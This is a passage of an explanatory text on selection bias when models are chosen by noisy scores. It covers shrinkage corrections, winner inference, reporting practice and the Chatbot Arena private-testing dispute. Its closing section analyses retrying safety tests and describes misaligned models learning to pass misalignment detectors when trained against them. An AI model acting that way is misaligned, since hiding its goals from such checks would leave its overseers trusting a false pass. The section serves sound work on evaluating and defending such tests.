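If the candidates are scored on the same prompts, the corrected score still contains the error they share, which is about 2.3 points when the candidates disagree on 21% of the prompts. The corrected score's typical error is then about 2.6 points, compared with 3.2 points for a score on 200 fresh prompts.

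### Why the expected disappointment disappears

A raw score is unbiased only for a candidate fixed in advance. The posterior mean is the average true quality of all the candidates that would produce the observed scores. The scores alone determine which candidate wins, so once they are known, learning that a candidate won doesn't change its posterior mean.

Let v_i be the posterior mean of candidate i given all the scores, and let w be the candidate with the highest v_i. For every possible set of scores,

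average of q_w given the scores = v_w.

The average of q_w − v_w is therefore zero. The same argument applies to any rule that uses only the scores, such as stopping a search after a lucky result. No other rule using the same scores can find a better candidate on average, because v_w is the highest expected quality available.

Shrinking the scores assumes that the candidates come from a distribution like the prior. If the prior is wrong, the corrected score can be too high or too low.

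### When the correction changes the choice

If all candidates have the same prior and equally noisy scores, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged. In the illustration, the winner's score drops from 76.7% to 71.2% and the runner-up's from 75.0% to 70.9%. The correction can still matter when the developer compares the winner with a model outside the group. If tests on thousands of prompts have shown that the model already in use is 72% accurate, the developer would replace it based on the winner's raw score but keep it based on the corrected score.

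Shrinking can change the order of candidates when some scores are noisier than others. In another invented example, suppose candidate A scores 74% on 50 items, candidate B scores 72% on 500, and the prior has a mean of 68% and a spread of 2 points.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 74% | 72% |
| Items | 50 | 500 |
| Noise e | 6.5 points | 2.05 points |
| Reliability | 0.087 | 0.488 |
| Corrected score | 68.5% | 70.0% |

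B leads by 1.4 points before rounding and has about a 73% chance of being the better candidate. A would need to score about 90% on its 50 items to tie B.

Some scores are noisier than others when developers test promising candidates on more items than the rest. Suppose ten candidates have 50 items each, another ten have 500, and the prior is the same for all. More than nine times in ten, the highest raw score belongs to a candidate with 50 items. Choosing by raw score yields a candidate that is truly about 1.1 points better than average, compared with about 2.2 points when choosing by corrected score.

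The prior mean can also differ between candidates. Earlier, the last checkpoint tended to be 1.5 points better than the average candidate, and one compromise was to keep it unless a challenger led by a wide margin. Shrinking each score towards its own prior mean gives the size of that margin. If the default's prior mean is h points higher and the spread and noise are the same for both, the challenger should win only if its score is ahead by more than

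h × e²/s².

In the illustration, the margin is 1.5 × 10.5/2.25, or 7 points. If the candidates share prompts and the noise variance is halved, the margin falls to 3.5 points.

### Taking the prior from the candidates

Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the scores themselves. The prior mean is the average score, and the prior's spread comes from the earlier calculation, which gave a reliability of 0.30 for the 20 invented candidates on shared prompts.

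The best-known justification for such shrinkage doesn't require a prior at all. In 1961, the statisticians James and Stein proved that when someone estimates three or more quantities with equal noise, shrinking the estimates lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. The version that shrinks towards the average score needs at least four candidates and multiplies each deviation by

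1 − (K − 3)e²/(sum of squared deviations from the average).

For scores on shared prompts, the formula uses the candidate-specific noise variance, 5.25, in place of e². If the scores have a variance of 7.5, the factor is 1 − 17 × 5.25/142.5, or 0.37. This is a little higher than 1 − 5.25/7.5, or 0.30, because K − 3 compensates for the way dividing by a variance estimated from few scores exaggerates the noise share.

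The James-Stein guarantee covers the total error of all 20 corrected scores, but the developer reports only the winner's score. The total error can fall even when the corrected score of one truly outstanding candidate is much too low. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) note this weakness in *Valuing Winners*, a study of experiments in which a firm tests several treatments and deploys the best. They add that the estimate of the spread is noisy when there are few candidates.

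With only two candidates, the method often gives no useful answer. Berman and colleagues estimate s² by squaring the gap between the scores, subtracting both noise variances and halving the result, and they set it to zero if it is negative. If the two candidates have independent noise of 3.24 points, their scores must be at least 4.6 points apart for the estimate to be above zero. If they score 70% and 74%, the estimate is zero and both corrected scores are 72%. The developer should still prefer the one that scored 74%, since nothing favours the other.

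Tweedie's formula, which the statistician Bradley Efron has promoted as a remedy for selection bias, avoids assuming a normal prior. If the noise is normal with a known standard deviation, then

posterior mean = score + e² × (slope of the logarithm of the density of scores, at that score).

The density describes how common each score is among the candidates. Near the top, scores quickly become rarer, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the score. If the density is normal, the slope is −(score − m)/(s² + e²), and the formula becomes the ordinary correction. The method works well with thousands of scores, as in studies of gene activity. Twenty checkpoints are too few to estimate the density near the highest score, where the developer needs it.

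### Taking the prior from earlier runs

Earlier runs of the same kind provide a prior that doesn't depend on the current scores. If a developer rescored candidates from those runs on fresh prompts, they can fit a straight line that predicts the fresh score from the selection score. The slope of that line is the shrinkage factor, so the developer doesn't need to estimate s and e separately.

Using only the past winners is simpler but imprecise. Suppose the winners of four earlier runs led the average candidate by 6, 8, 5 and 7 points on the selection set, and by 1, 2, 0.5 and 1.5 points on 200 fresh prompts. The fresh leads total 5 points and the selection leads total 26, a ratio of 0.19. Noise in the fresh scores alone gives this ratio a standard error of about 0.17, so the developer needs many more runs or more fresh prompts.

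### Fitting a curve through neighbouring checkpoints

Quality often changes gradually during training, so a checkpoint's neighbours give better information about it than the average of the whole run does. Suppose one checkpoint scores 77%, while the two before it score 70% and 71%, as do the two after it. Later in the run, five consecutive checkpoints score 73%, 74%, 74%, 75% and 73%. The first group contains the highest raw score, but its average is 71.8% and the later group's is 73.8%, so smoothing over five checkpoints favours the middle of the later group.

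Averaging over five checkpoints would reduce the noise from 3.24 to 1.45 points if it were independent, but neighbouring checkpoints share some of their noise, so the actual reduction is smaller. Averaging also flattens real peaks. If quality is a quarter of a point lower one step from the peak on either side and one point lower two steps away, the five-checkpoint average is half a point below the peak. In reinforcement learning, where quality can jump from one checkpoint to the next, averaging over a wide window can hide the best checkpoint.

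Bayesian optimization already fits such a curve. It usually uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar settings tend to have similar quality. The model's posterior mean at each setting combines all the scores so far, giving more weight to those from similar settings. If a setting has no close neighbours, its posterior mean is its own score shrunk towards the prior mean.

When the search ends, the developer can keep the setting with the highest observed score or the one with the highest posterior mean. The second choice follows Smith and Winkler's rule and protects better against a single lucky score. Considering only the settings that the search tried is safest, because the fitted curve may peak where there are no data.

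Any curve of this kind fits errors that vary smoothly across settings as if they were real differences, so it can show a false peak where similar settings have similar errors on a fixed validation set. Reshuffling the split for each setting reduces this risk.

### The one-standard-error rule

In 1984, Breiman and colleagues popularized another correction, the one-standard-error rule, for choosing the size of a decision tree. The developer subtracts the standard error of the best score from that score and takes the simplest candidate that scores above the result. For checkpoints or KL penalties, "simplest" could mean the earliest checkpoint or the strongest penalty. The rule works like an implicit prior in favour of simple candidates.

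The rule always uses a margin of one standard error, but the right margin depends on how much the candidates differ. If the simpler candidate's prior mean is 1.5 points higher and the real spread is 1.5 points, the formula h × e²/s² gives a margin of 7 points on 200 prompts, or 2.2 standard errors. On 3,200 prompts, it gives 0.4 points, about half a standard error. With this prior, the rule makes it too easy to switch to the complex candidate on the small set and too hard on the large one.

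The rule can also help with a biased judge, at least when there are few prompts. In the invented sweep of KL penalties, the weakest penalty had the highest judged score, 9, and the worst true quality, −1. If the scores came out exactly as listed and the standard error were 3.2 points, the rule would accept any score above 5.8 and pick the next penalty up, which has a true quality of 3. With 3,200 prompts, the cutoff would rise to 8.2 and the rule would pick the weakest penalty.

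### Inference on winners

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey published a method in 2024 that needs no prior. As Berman and colleagues explain it, the winner's possible scores follow a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up's score cut off, because its score must be higher than the runner-up's. The method estimates the winner's true quality as the value at which the observed score would be the median of this truncated distribution. This estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, whatever the candidates' true qualities are. The confidence interval runs between the true qualities at which the observed score would be unusually high and unusually low.

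In the illustration, suppose the winner scores 76.7%, the runner-up scores 75.0%, and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 3.24 points. These formulas then give an estimate of about 73.5%, well below the raw score but above the shrunken estimate of 71.2%. If the runner-up had scored only 70%, the estimate would be 76.6%, almost the same as the raw score.

The price of doing without a prior is a wide interval. In the case with a runner-up at 75.0%, the 95% intervals are approximately:

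| Method | Interval for the winner's accuracy | Width in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval, no correction | 70.3% to 83.1% | 13 |
| Conditional on winning | 53.5% to 82.6% | 29 |
| Hybrid | 65% to 83% | 18 |
| Shrinkage, if the prior is right | 68.5% to 74% | 5 |

When the top two scores are nearly tied, the conditional interval can become infinitely long. Andrews and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid, which limits the interval to a range wide enough to cover the true qualities of all the candidates at once with high probability. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the hybrid's intervals were more stable but often wider than necessary. With right-or-wrong outcomes and small samples, however, they contained the true value too rarely.

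### Whether a correction improves the decision

Berman and colleagues consider a third quantity besides inflation and regret: the winner's score minus the true quality of the best candidate. Regret equals inflation minus this quantity, so a method can give an accurate score for the winner without helping to pick a better candidate.

They simulated experiments with two options and between 20 and 100 observations in total, repeating each setting 20,000 times. For regret, it was best to keep the higher raw average based on all the data. With equally noisy scores, shrinkage doesn't reorder the options, and sample splitting makes the choice worse because only part of the data goes into it. With two options whose true qualities differ by Δ,

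expected regret = Δ × (chance that the worse option scores higher).

Suppose two candidates truly differ by 2 points and each is scored on its own set of 200 prompts. The worse one wins 33% of the time, so the expected regret is 0.66 points. If the developer uses only half of the prompts to choose, the worse candidate wins 38% of the time and the expected regret rises to 0.76 points.

The best method for reporting an accurate score depended on the gap between the options. When the options were equally good, cross-fitting, which is nested cross-validation with two folds, had the least bias. When they differed by 0.8 standard deviations of an individual outcome, the uncorrected score was best on every measure. In between, shrinkage, the uncorrected score and other methods each did best on some measure.

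Differences between checkpoints are usually at the small end of that scale. At 70% accuracy, the score on a single right-or-wrong question has a standard deviation of 46 percentage points, so a two-point gap between checkpoints is about 0.04 standard deviations. The most relevant test is therefore Berman and colleagues' simulation based on data from Optimizely, a platform on which companies test versions of their web pages. They divided 5,700 simulated visitors among two to ten versions, with average gaps of 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations between the best two. Choosing the highest raw score again gave the lowest regret for every number of versions. Shrinkage gave the lowest mean squared error when there were few versions, and the bootstrap did better when there were more.

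The bootstrap corrects a score by simulation. It draws new data sets from the observed one, picks a winner in each, measures how inflated that winner's score is, and subtracts the average inflation from the real winner's score. Gelman and his coauthors compared a version of it with hierarchical Bayesian shrinkage in their 2007 paper on decision trees. The simplest bootstrap treats the observed differences between candidates as real, although they are partly noise, so in the illustration it would remove only about 4.1 of the 5.5 points of inflation. The refined versions in *Valuing Winners* address this, but their results depend on settings the user has to choose.

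Correcting the bias in a score can even make a decision harder. A company with a well-tested default wants to know whether the challenger is good enough to justify switching. Berman and colleagues point out that removing the bias often makes the estimate more variable, sometimes so much that the company can no longer tell whether the challenger is better. Calibrated acceptance thresholds had mixed results in repeated selection for a related reason, since a cautious rule also rejects real improvements.

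### Errors in the prior

An invented prior can mislead, and how badly depends on which part of it is wrong. The next table shows the effect of the developer assuming the wrong spread in the illustration, where the true lead is 1.2 points and the measured lead is 6.7.

| Assumed spread, in points | Corrected lead | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| 1.5 (correct) | 1.2 | 0 |
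| 3 | 3.1 | +1.9 |
| 6 | 5.2 | +4.0 |
| No correction | 6.7 | +5.5 |

Every assumed spread gives a more accurate answer than no correction, and even assuming that the candidates don't differ at all gives an answer only 1.2 points off. A wrong prior mean causes a larger error. If the developer assumes a mean of 60% for candidates that truly average 70%, the winner's corrected score is about 63% instead of 71%. Shrinking towards the average of the candidates' own scores is therefore safer than shrinking towards a guess.

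In the comparison of A and B, B stays ahead for any assumed spread up to about 8.4 points. The choice is more sensitive to the prior mean, because A moves ahead if the mean exceeds about 71.6%. A developer can calculate these switching points and consider whether a prior beyond them is plausible. Near a switching point, the two candidates have almost the same expected quality, so a small error in the prior leads to little loss of expected quality.

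A normal prior also works poorly when differences between candidates are heavy-tailed, because it shrinks rare real improvements too much and ordinary lucky scores too little. The Optimizely simulation assumes that 82% of versions have no effect and that the effects of the rest have a standard deviation of about 8 points, which makes the overall standard deviation about 3.5 points. With 570 visitors per version, a normal prior with the overall standard deviation shrinks a measured gain of 12 points to 9, whereas the correct posterior mean is about 11.3. It shrinks a gain of 3 points to 2.2, whereas the correct value is only about 0.4. A prior that mixes "no difference" with "large difference" fixes this if the developer can estimate the proportions. Otherwise, they can score an unusually good candidate on more items.

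Shrinkage doesn't remove the judge's bias. If the judge overrates every candidate by five points, the average score is also five points too high, and so are all the corrected scores. If the bias differs between candidates, the formula treats those differences as real differences in quality and shrinks the scores too little.

Human ratings of the same candidates can provide a better correction. The developer fits a line that predicts the human rating from the judge's score and uses the line's slope in place of the reliability. In the sweep of KL penalties, the slope between true quality and judged score is about −0.01, so all five models would get almost the same corrected score. That is the right result, because the judge's ranking was useless there.

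### The debate over whether there is a practical cure

Writers on charity also have to choose among options with uncertain estimates, and they disagree about this correction. Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the Bayesian solution straightforward. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, disputes this. The essay accepts that the correction may work very well for organisations with plenty of data on both their past estimates and the results, but argues that most philanthropists have no such data. It borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that needs something nobody has, in this case a well-founded prior. A person who knows nothing might assign equal probabilities to all outcomes, but the essay objects that "a state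 of ignorance is not a probability distribution."

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, preferred to adjust estimates by intuition because a formal prior would leave out much of what he knew. An essay on Coverage Critic responds that anyone who can describe a prior can also calculate with it, so an adjustment that can't be calculated is ordinary critical thinking, not a Bayesian method. The essay offers no formula of its own, but recommends distrusting models outside the range where people have tested them, evaluating each option with several models, and funding work whose results can be observed.

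Some readers answered that these recommendations are still subject to the curse. If a funder picks the option that looks good under the most models, the number of favourable models becomes the score, and luck inflates that too. They also argued that every method rests on assumptions and that an uncertain correction can still be better than none. Other readers supported the essay, noting that Smith and Winkler's result holds for any prior, even an absurd one, because it averages over candidates drawn from that same prior. It therefore can't guarantee that the corrected estimates will agree with later measurements. GiveWell responded that it had looked for a way to adjust its models and found nothing promising, so it would keep examining its research more closely instead.

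The objection about missing data is weaker for a developer choosing checkpoints. The developer can measure the noise, collect scores from many similar runs and test the winners on fresh prompts within days, whereas a charity may wait years to learn what a grant achieved. The objection is strong again when the developer relies on an LLM judge that nobody has compared with human ratings, or when the candidates come from a training method with no earlier runs.

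A developer can test the prior by recording each winner's corrected score before scoring it on fresh prompts. Over many selections, the differences between the corrected and fresh scores should average about zero. If the fresh scores are consistently lower, the prior's spread is probably too large or its mean too high, and the developer should shrink scores more next time.

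## Reporting a selected model and checking other people's claims

A reported accuracy of 76% could come from a model that a developer trained and tested once, or from the highest-scoring of 50 models, probably helped by luck. Readers can't tell which from the number alone, so the developer has to explain how they got it.

### What a report should contain

A report on a selected model should give:

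- the number of candidates the developer scored, including runs they abandoned after seeing a score
- the evaluator and the rule for picking the winner
- the winner's score on a fresh set, with the number of items and the standard error
- the default's score on the same fresh set, and the difference between the two with its error
- whether the claim is about one particular model or about a training recipe

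A few sentences are enough to report the result of the illustration with 20 candidates and 200 prompts. The developer scored 20 checkpoints of one run on 200 prompts and kept the one with the most correct answers. The selected checkpoint scored 71.5% on 800 fresh prompts, with a standard error of 1.6 points. The last checkpoint scored 70.5% on the same prompts, so the difference is 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 4.2. The claim applies only to these weights.

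If the developer had no fresh set, a reader who knows the number of candidates can still estimate the inflation. On 200 prompts, the best of three equally good candidates scores about 2.7 points too high on average, and the best of 50 about 7.3. The number of candidates includes runs the developer dropped because of low scores and settings they tried a month earlier on the same prompts, but not runs that crashed before anyone scored them.

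The developer has to score the default on the same fresh prompts to keep the benefit of pairing. If they instead copied its score from a published table based on 800 other prompts, the standard error of the difference would rise from 1.6 to 2.3 points for a typical pair of models.

A claim about a recipe needs more training runs. In the earlier example of 20 hyperparameter settings, only about a third of the winner's real lead remained after retraining with a new seed. A developer who recommends a setting to others should retrain it with several seeds and report the average and spread of those runs, leaving out the run that won.

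### Expected best performance

Many papers compare model families rather than single models, and the result can depend on how many settings the researchers tried. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) described the usual practice in natural language processing as tuning a model, evaluating the best version on the test set and reporting its score as an estimate of what the whole family can do. The paper proposed reporting the expected validation score of the best of n settings, for every n up to the number tried.

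Suppose that one family's true accuracies average 70% with a spread of 1 point across settings, and another's average 68% with a spread of 3 points. Without noise, the expected best of n settings is 70 + κ_n for the first family and 68 + 3κ_n for the second. The first family has the higher expected best with up to three settings, and the second with four or more. A paper that reports only the best of 20 settings would therefore mislead a reader who can try only two.

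The researchers don't need to repeat the search to draw this curve. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), a critical follow-up, sets out the reasoning. If F(v) is the chance that one randomly drawn setting scores at most v, the chance that all n settings do is F(v)^n. Replacing F with the distribution of the B observed scores, sorted from lowest to highest, gives the estimate

expected best of n = Σ v_i × [(i/B)^n − ((i−1)/B)^n].

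With scores of 68, 70 and 75 and n = 2, the weights are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, and the estimate is 72.6. This is a little low, because the formula allows the same score to be drawn twice. Averaging the better score of each of the three possible pairs gives 73.3, which is unbiased if the scores are independent draws.

The curve shows how the result depends on tuning effort, but it is still inflated because it plots the same validation scores used to pick the winner. The next table applies the normal selection model to the illustration.

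| Candidates tried | Expected best score on 200 prompts | Expected true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 74.2% | 70.7% |
| 10 | 75.5% | 71.0% |
| 20 | 76.7% | 71.2% |

A reader of the middle column would conclude that trying 20 candidates adds almost seven points, when it adds about one. The developer can plot the right-hand column by scoring all the candidates on a fresh set and, for each n, averaging the winners' fresh scores over many random groups of n candidates. The averages stay unbiased as long as nobody picks a candidate by its fresh score.

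### A check for outsiders

A reader can check a published lead by asking how large it would be if all the candidates were equally good.

1. Calculate the noise in one score, √(p(1−p)/n), from the accuracy p and the number of test items n.
2. Count the candidates, or guess if the report doesn't give the number.
3. Multiply the noise by κ_K, which is 1.87 for 20 candidates.

If 20 models all have a true accuracy of 70% and each is scored on its own independent sample of 200 prompts, the leader will on average score about 6 points above the group mean, so a lead of that size doesn't show that the leader is better. A lead of 9 points or more would arise by chance about one time in 20. The gap between first and second place averages 1.5 points. If all the models answer the same prompts and disagree as often as typical pairs do, the expected lead over the group mean falls to about 4.3 points.

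If a report omits the number of candidates, the reader can estimate how many would produce the claimed lead by chance. Suppose a developer announces 75% on 500 prompts for a tuned model and 71% for the standard setting. The standard error of each score is about 2 points, so the lead is about twice the standard error. On average, the best of roughly 25 equally good candidates would show such a lead. Trying five learning rates with five seeds each already takes 25 runs, so the lead is not convincing without a fresh score.

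The result is only a rough guide, because near-duplicate checkpoints make the lead expected by chance smaller and adaptive reuse of the prompts can make it much larger. The check also can't detect a biased judge.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A public leaderboard may not show the number of candidates at all. On Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength θ and assumes that model i beats model j with probability θ_i/(θ_i + θ_j). The Arena score is 1,000 + 400 log₁₀ θ, so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51.4%. A score based on n votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 347/√n, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes.

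*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies anonymously tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the version they chose. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 comparisons and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic laboratories. Some attributions may be wrong because they rely on the models' own answers, and Meta's count probably stands out because the company was about to release Llama 4.

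The version on the leaderboard could also differ from the one released to the public. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena added the public version as a separate entry and promised to update its policies.

#### How much the best of many variants gains

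Estimates of the advantage from private testing range from 11 to about 100 points, partly because they measure different things. Singh and colleagues state in their summary that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but their main text reports a simulated gain of about 50 points from 20 variants. The larger figure appears to come from an earlier simulation, which LMArena criticised for arbitrarily choosing the spread between variants.

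| Estimate | Variants | Assumption | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary of findings | 10 | variants differ in quality | about 100 |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | variants differ in quality | about 50 |
| Singh and colleagues, appendix | 50 | identical variants, 3,000 votes each | 17.7 |
| Normal selection model | 50 | identical variants, 3,000 votes each | 14 |
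| LMArena | 50 | inflation only, 3,000 votes | about 11 |

The appendix figure is higher than the one from the normal selection model because it uses the approximation √(2 ln K), which gives 2.80 for K = 50 variants, instead of the exact κ of 2.25.

The gain is all inflation when the variants are identical, but much of it is real when they differ. The appendix also considers 50 variants whose true scores have a spread of 20 points. With 3,000 votes each, the winner's score would average 47 points above the middle of the group, with 43 points from true quality and 4 from inflation. Singh and colleagues call the entire gain a bias and point out that it doesn't vanish however many votes the site collects, but it persists because most of it comes from picking a better model.

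LMArena makes this distinction in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, arguing that any sizeable boost has to come from real improvement and that helping providers find their best model is good. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, draws the same distinction when it objects that the original simulation mixed real differences between variants with sampling noise.

The operators are right about the inflation, but the ranking can still mislead. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models, one weaker on average. The weaker family ranked higher when its provider could test several variants and the other provider submitted only one. A leaderboard comparison of two companies therefore partly reflects how many attempts each had, as well as what each can build.

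The voters may also reward something other than what the reader cares about. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, hardly changed, going from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show that the same training would raise a score based on human votes. But it does show that a model can improve greatly on prompts of this type without improving on others.

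#### Two experiments on the live site

Singh and colleagues also submitted pairs of their own models to the site. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena objected that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap. The intervals extend about 21 points on either side, so if they are 95% intervals, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 15 points, and a 17-point gap is unremarkable. The 38-point gap between the different versions is about 2.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly 3% of the time, so the gap is probably at least partly real.

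Both sides can therefore accept the first experiment and disagree about what follows from it. Noise of this size is normal, but it moves models several places on a leaderboard. The top of such rankings can be even more fragile. Huang, Shen and colleagues found that removing as few as 0.003% of the matches, if they are the most influential ones, can change which model comes first.

#### Access to votes and data

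Private testing also brings a provider more users' prompts, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of the comparisons they collected, while no model from Reka, a small company, exceeded 3.3%. Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of 243 public models had nearly stopped appearing in comparisons, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired.

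Some of the dispute over these shares was about which models count as open. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models because it left out models with public weights but restrictive licences. The revised paper counts both groups, and their shares add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure of 40.9%.

LMArena also denied giving anyone preferential treatment. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit variants if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say that Cohere had never tested models privately before their study.

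#### What the operators changed

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to permanently publish every variant's score and to limit each provider to perhaps three private variants at a time. In its reply, LMArena instead promised to label a score "provisional" if the provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to keep the label until the model had received 2,000 votes after release.

Fresh votes remove the inflation only if the score leaves out the old ones. If the best of 50 identical variants is 14 points too high after 3,000 votes, adding 2,000 fresh votes to the same pool still leaves it about 9 points too high.

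The leaderboard policy LMArena (2025) published in September lets every provider test several variants before release, as capacity allows. The provider gets the results privately, and the site removes the variant. If the provider later releases the model, its score counts as preliminary until "enough" fresh votes arrive. LMArena also promises a public list of retired models.

The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a provider that offers a model early on the site to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Once testing of a public model begins, the provider can't stop it, and the site will publish the score. These rules address the Llama 4 problem and the withdrawal of disappointing public results. Providers can still test any number of private variants, and the variants' scores stay private. The same is true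 under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version that appears to be newer. An outsider who wants to apply the identical-models check to a leaderboard entry therefore still has to guess the number of candidates.

### Retrying a safety test

A safety test also becomes a selection score when a developer discards models that fail it and trains new ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20% of training runs produce a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The test passes 95% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones.

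Out of 100 independent runs, 76 aligned models and 2 misaligned ones pass on average. If the developer keeps training new models until one passes, the chance that the accepted model is misaligned is 2/78, or 2.6%. Retrying doesn't raise this risk, because each new model is drawn independently from the same distribution and given the same test.

The risk rises if failures influence what the developer trains next. The developer might read the failed answers and add training examples that correct those answers without changing the model's goals. If misaligned models come to pass half the time, 10 of them pass for every 76 aligned ones, and the risk is 11.6%. If they learn to pass as often as aligned models do, the test can't distinguish the two, and the risk returns to 20%.

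Retesting the same model is also dangerous when the result varies between attempts. A misaligned model with an independent 10% chance of passing each time has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Nearly every aligned model will pass too. A developer who accepts any model that passes once in five attempts has a risk of about 9.3%.

#### Validating against a detector and training against it

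*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, uses a similar calculation to argue that developers should keep misalignment tests out of training. In the post's example, only 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, and the test gives the right answer for 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. The test is also easy to circumvent, because every misaligned model that fails it is very similar to one that passes.

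The post estimates that if the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, about 10% of the models that pass will be aligned, the same share as without the test. Training will probably make small changes that hide the misalignment, since those are the easiest way to avoid the penalty. If the developer instead runs the test only at the end and starts again with another random idea after each failure, equal numbers of aligned and misaligned models pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

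The post compares this to trying to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence, and the first one who can is probably a French speaker. Bob puts up a poster announcing the test and the prize. The first passer-by then looks up the translation, so Bob doesn't learn whether that person speaks French.

The writer concedes that, unlike in Alice's test, real developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next and usually aim for the highest score instead of a fixed pass mark. Both habits move them toward the adaptive case with the 11.6% risk. The writer expects the effect to be much weaker than that of training directly on the test, citing the general experience that overfitting to a validation set is a smaller problem. But that experience comes from ordinary tasks such as image classification, where developers can later find out whether the model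 works. They may never find out whether a model that passed a misalignment test was aligned.

#### Objections

The benefit of validation depends heavily on the starting numbers. If only 1% of models are aligned and aligned models pass validation only twice as often as misaligned ones, an accepted model has a 2% chance of being aligned, by the post's own calculation. Several detectors could help, but only if their mistakes are independent. A model that passes two independent detectors, each as good as the one in the example, has a 90% chance of being aligned.

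One commenter objects that training ideas don't succeed or fail independently. Alignment may be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do, and the number of failures before the first pass is evidence of which is true. In the invented example, suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that 20% or 90% of runs produce misaligned models. If the first model passes, the risk that it is misaligned is 11%. If the first fails and the second passes, the risk is 24%, and if a model passes after five failures, it is 48%. A report that omits the failures therefore leaves out information readers need to judge the passing result.

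Another objection is that keeping a test out of training isn't always better. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, written as a reply to the post, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many partial measures of alignment, and that developers should train on some of these and hold others in reserve. Holding a measure back preserves the ability to detect problems but gives up any improvement from training on it.

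Whether training on a measure helps depends on how much it improves the models and how much it weakens the test. In the post's example, suppose that training on the detector raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 30%. If misaligned models then pass 20% of the time instead of 10%, a model that passes has a 66% chance of being aligned, up from 50% with validation alone. The advantage disappears if misaligned models pass more than about 39% of the time. The developer can't easily measure that rate, because a misaligned model that has learned to pass looks the same on the test as an aligned one.

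A pass rate is hard to interpret without the test's sensitivity, which is the share of misaligned models it catches. *Calibrating alignment evals* compares a 97% pass rate on a test with 60% sensitivity to the same pass rate on a test with 99% sensitivity. In the example with 20% misaligned runs, a model that passes has a 9.5% chance of being misaligned if the test's sensitivity is 60%, and a 0.3% chance if it is 99%. Researchers can estimate sensitivity by testing models they have deliberately trained to be misaligned, but these may be easier to catch than models that became misaligned by accident. A report on a model that passed a safety test should give the estimated sensitivity, the number of models that failed before it, and what the developers changed after each failure.
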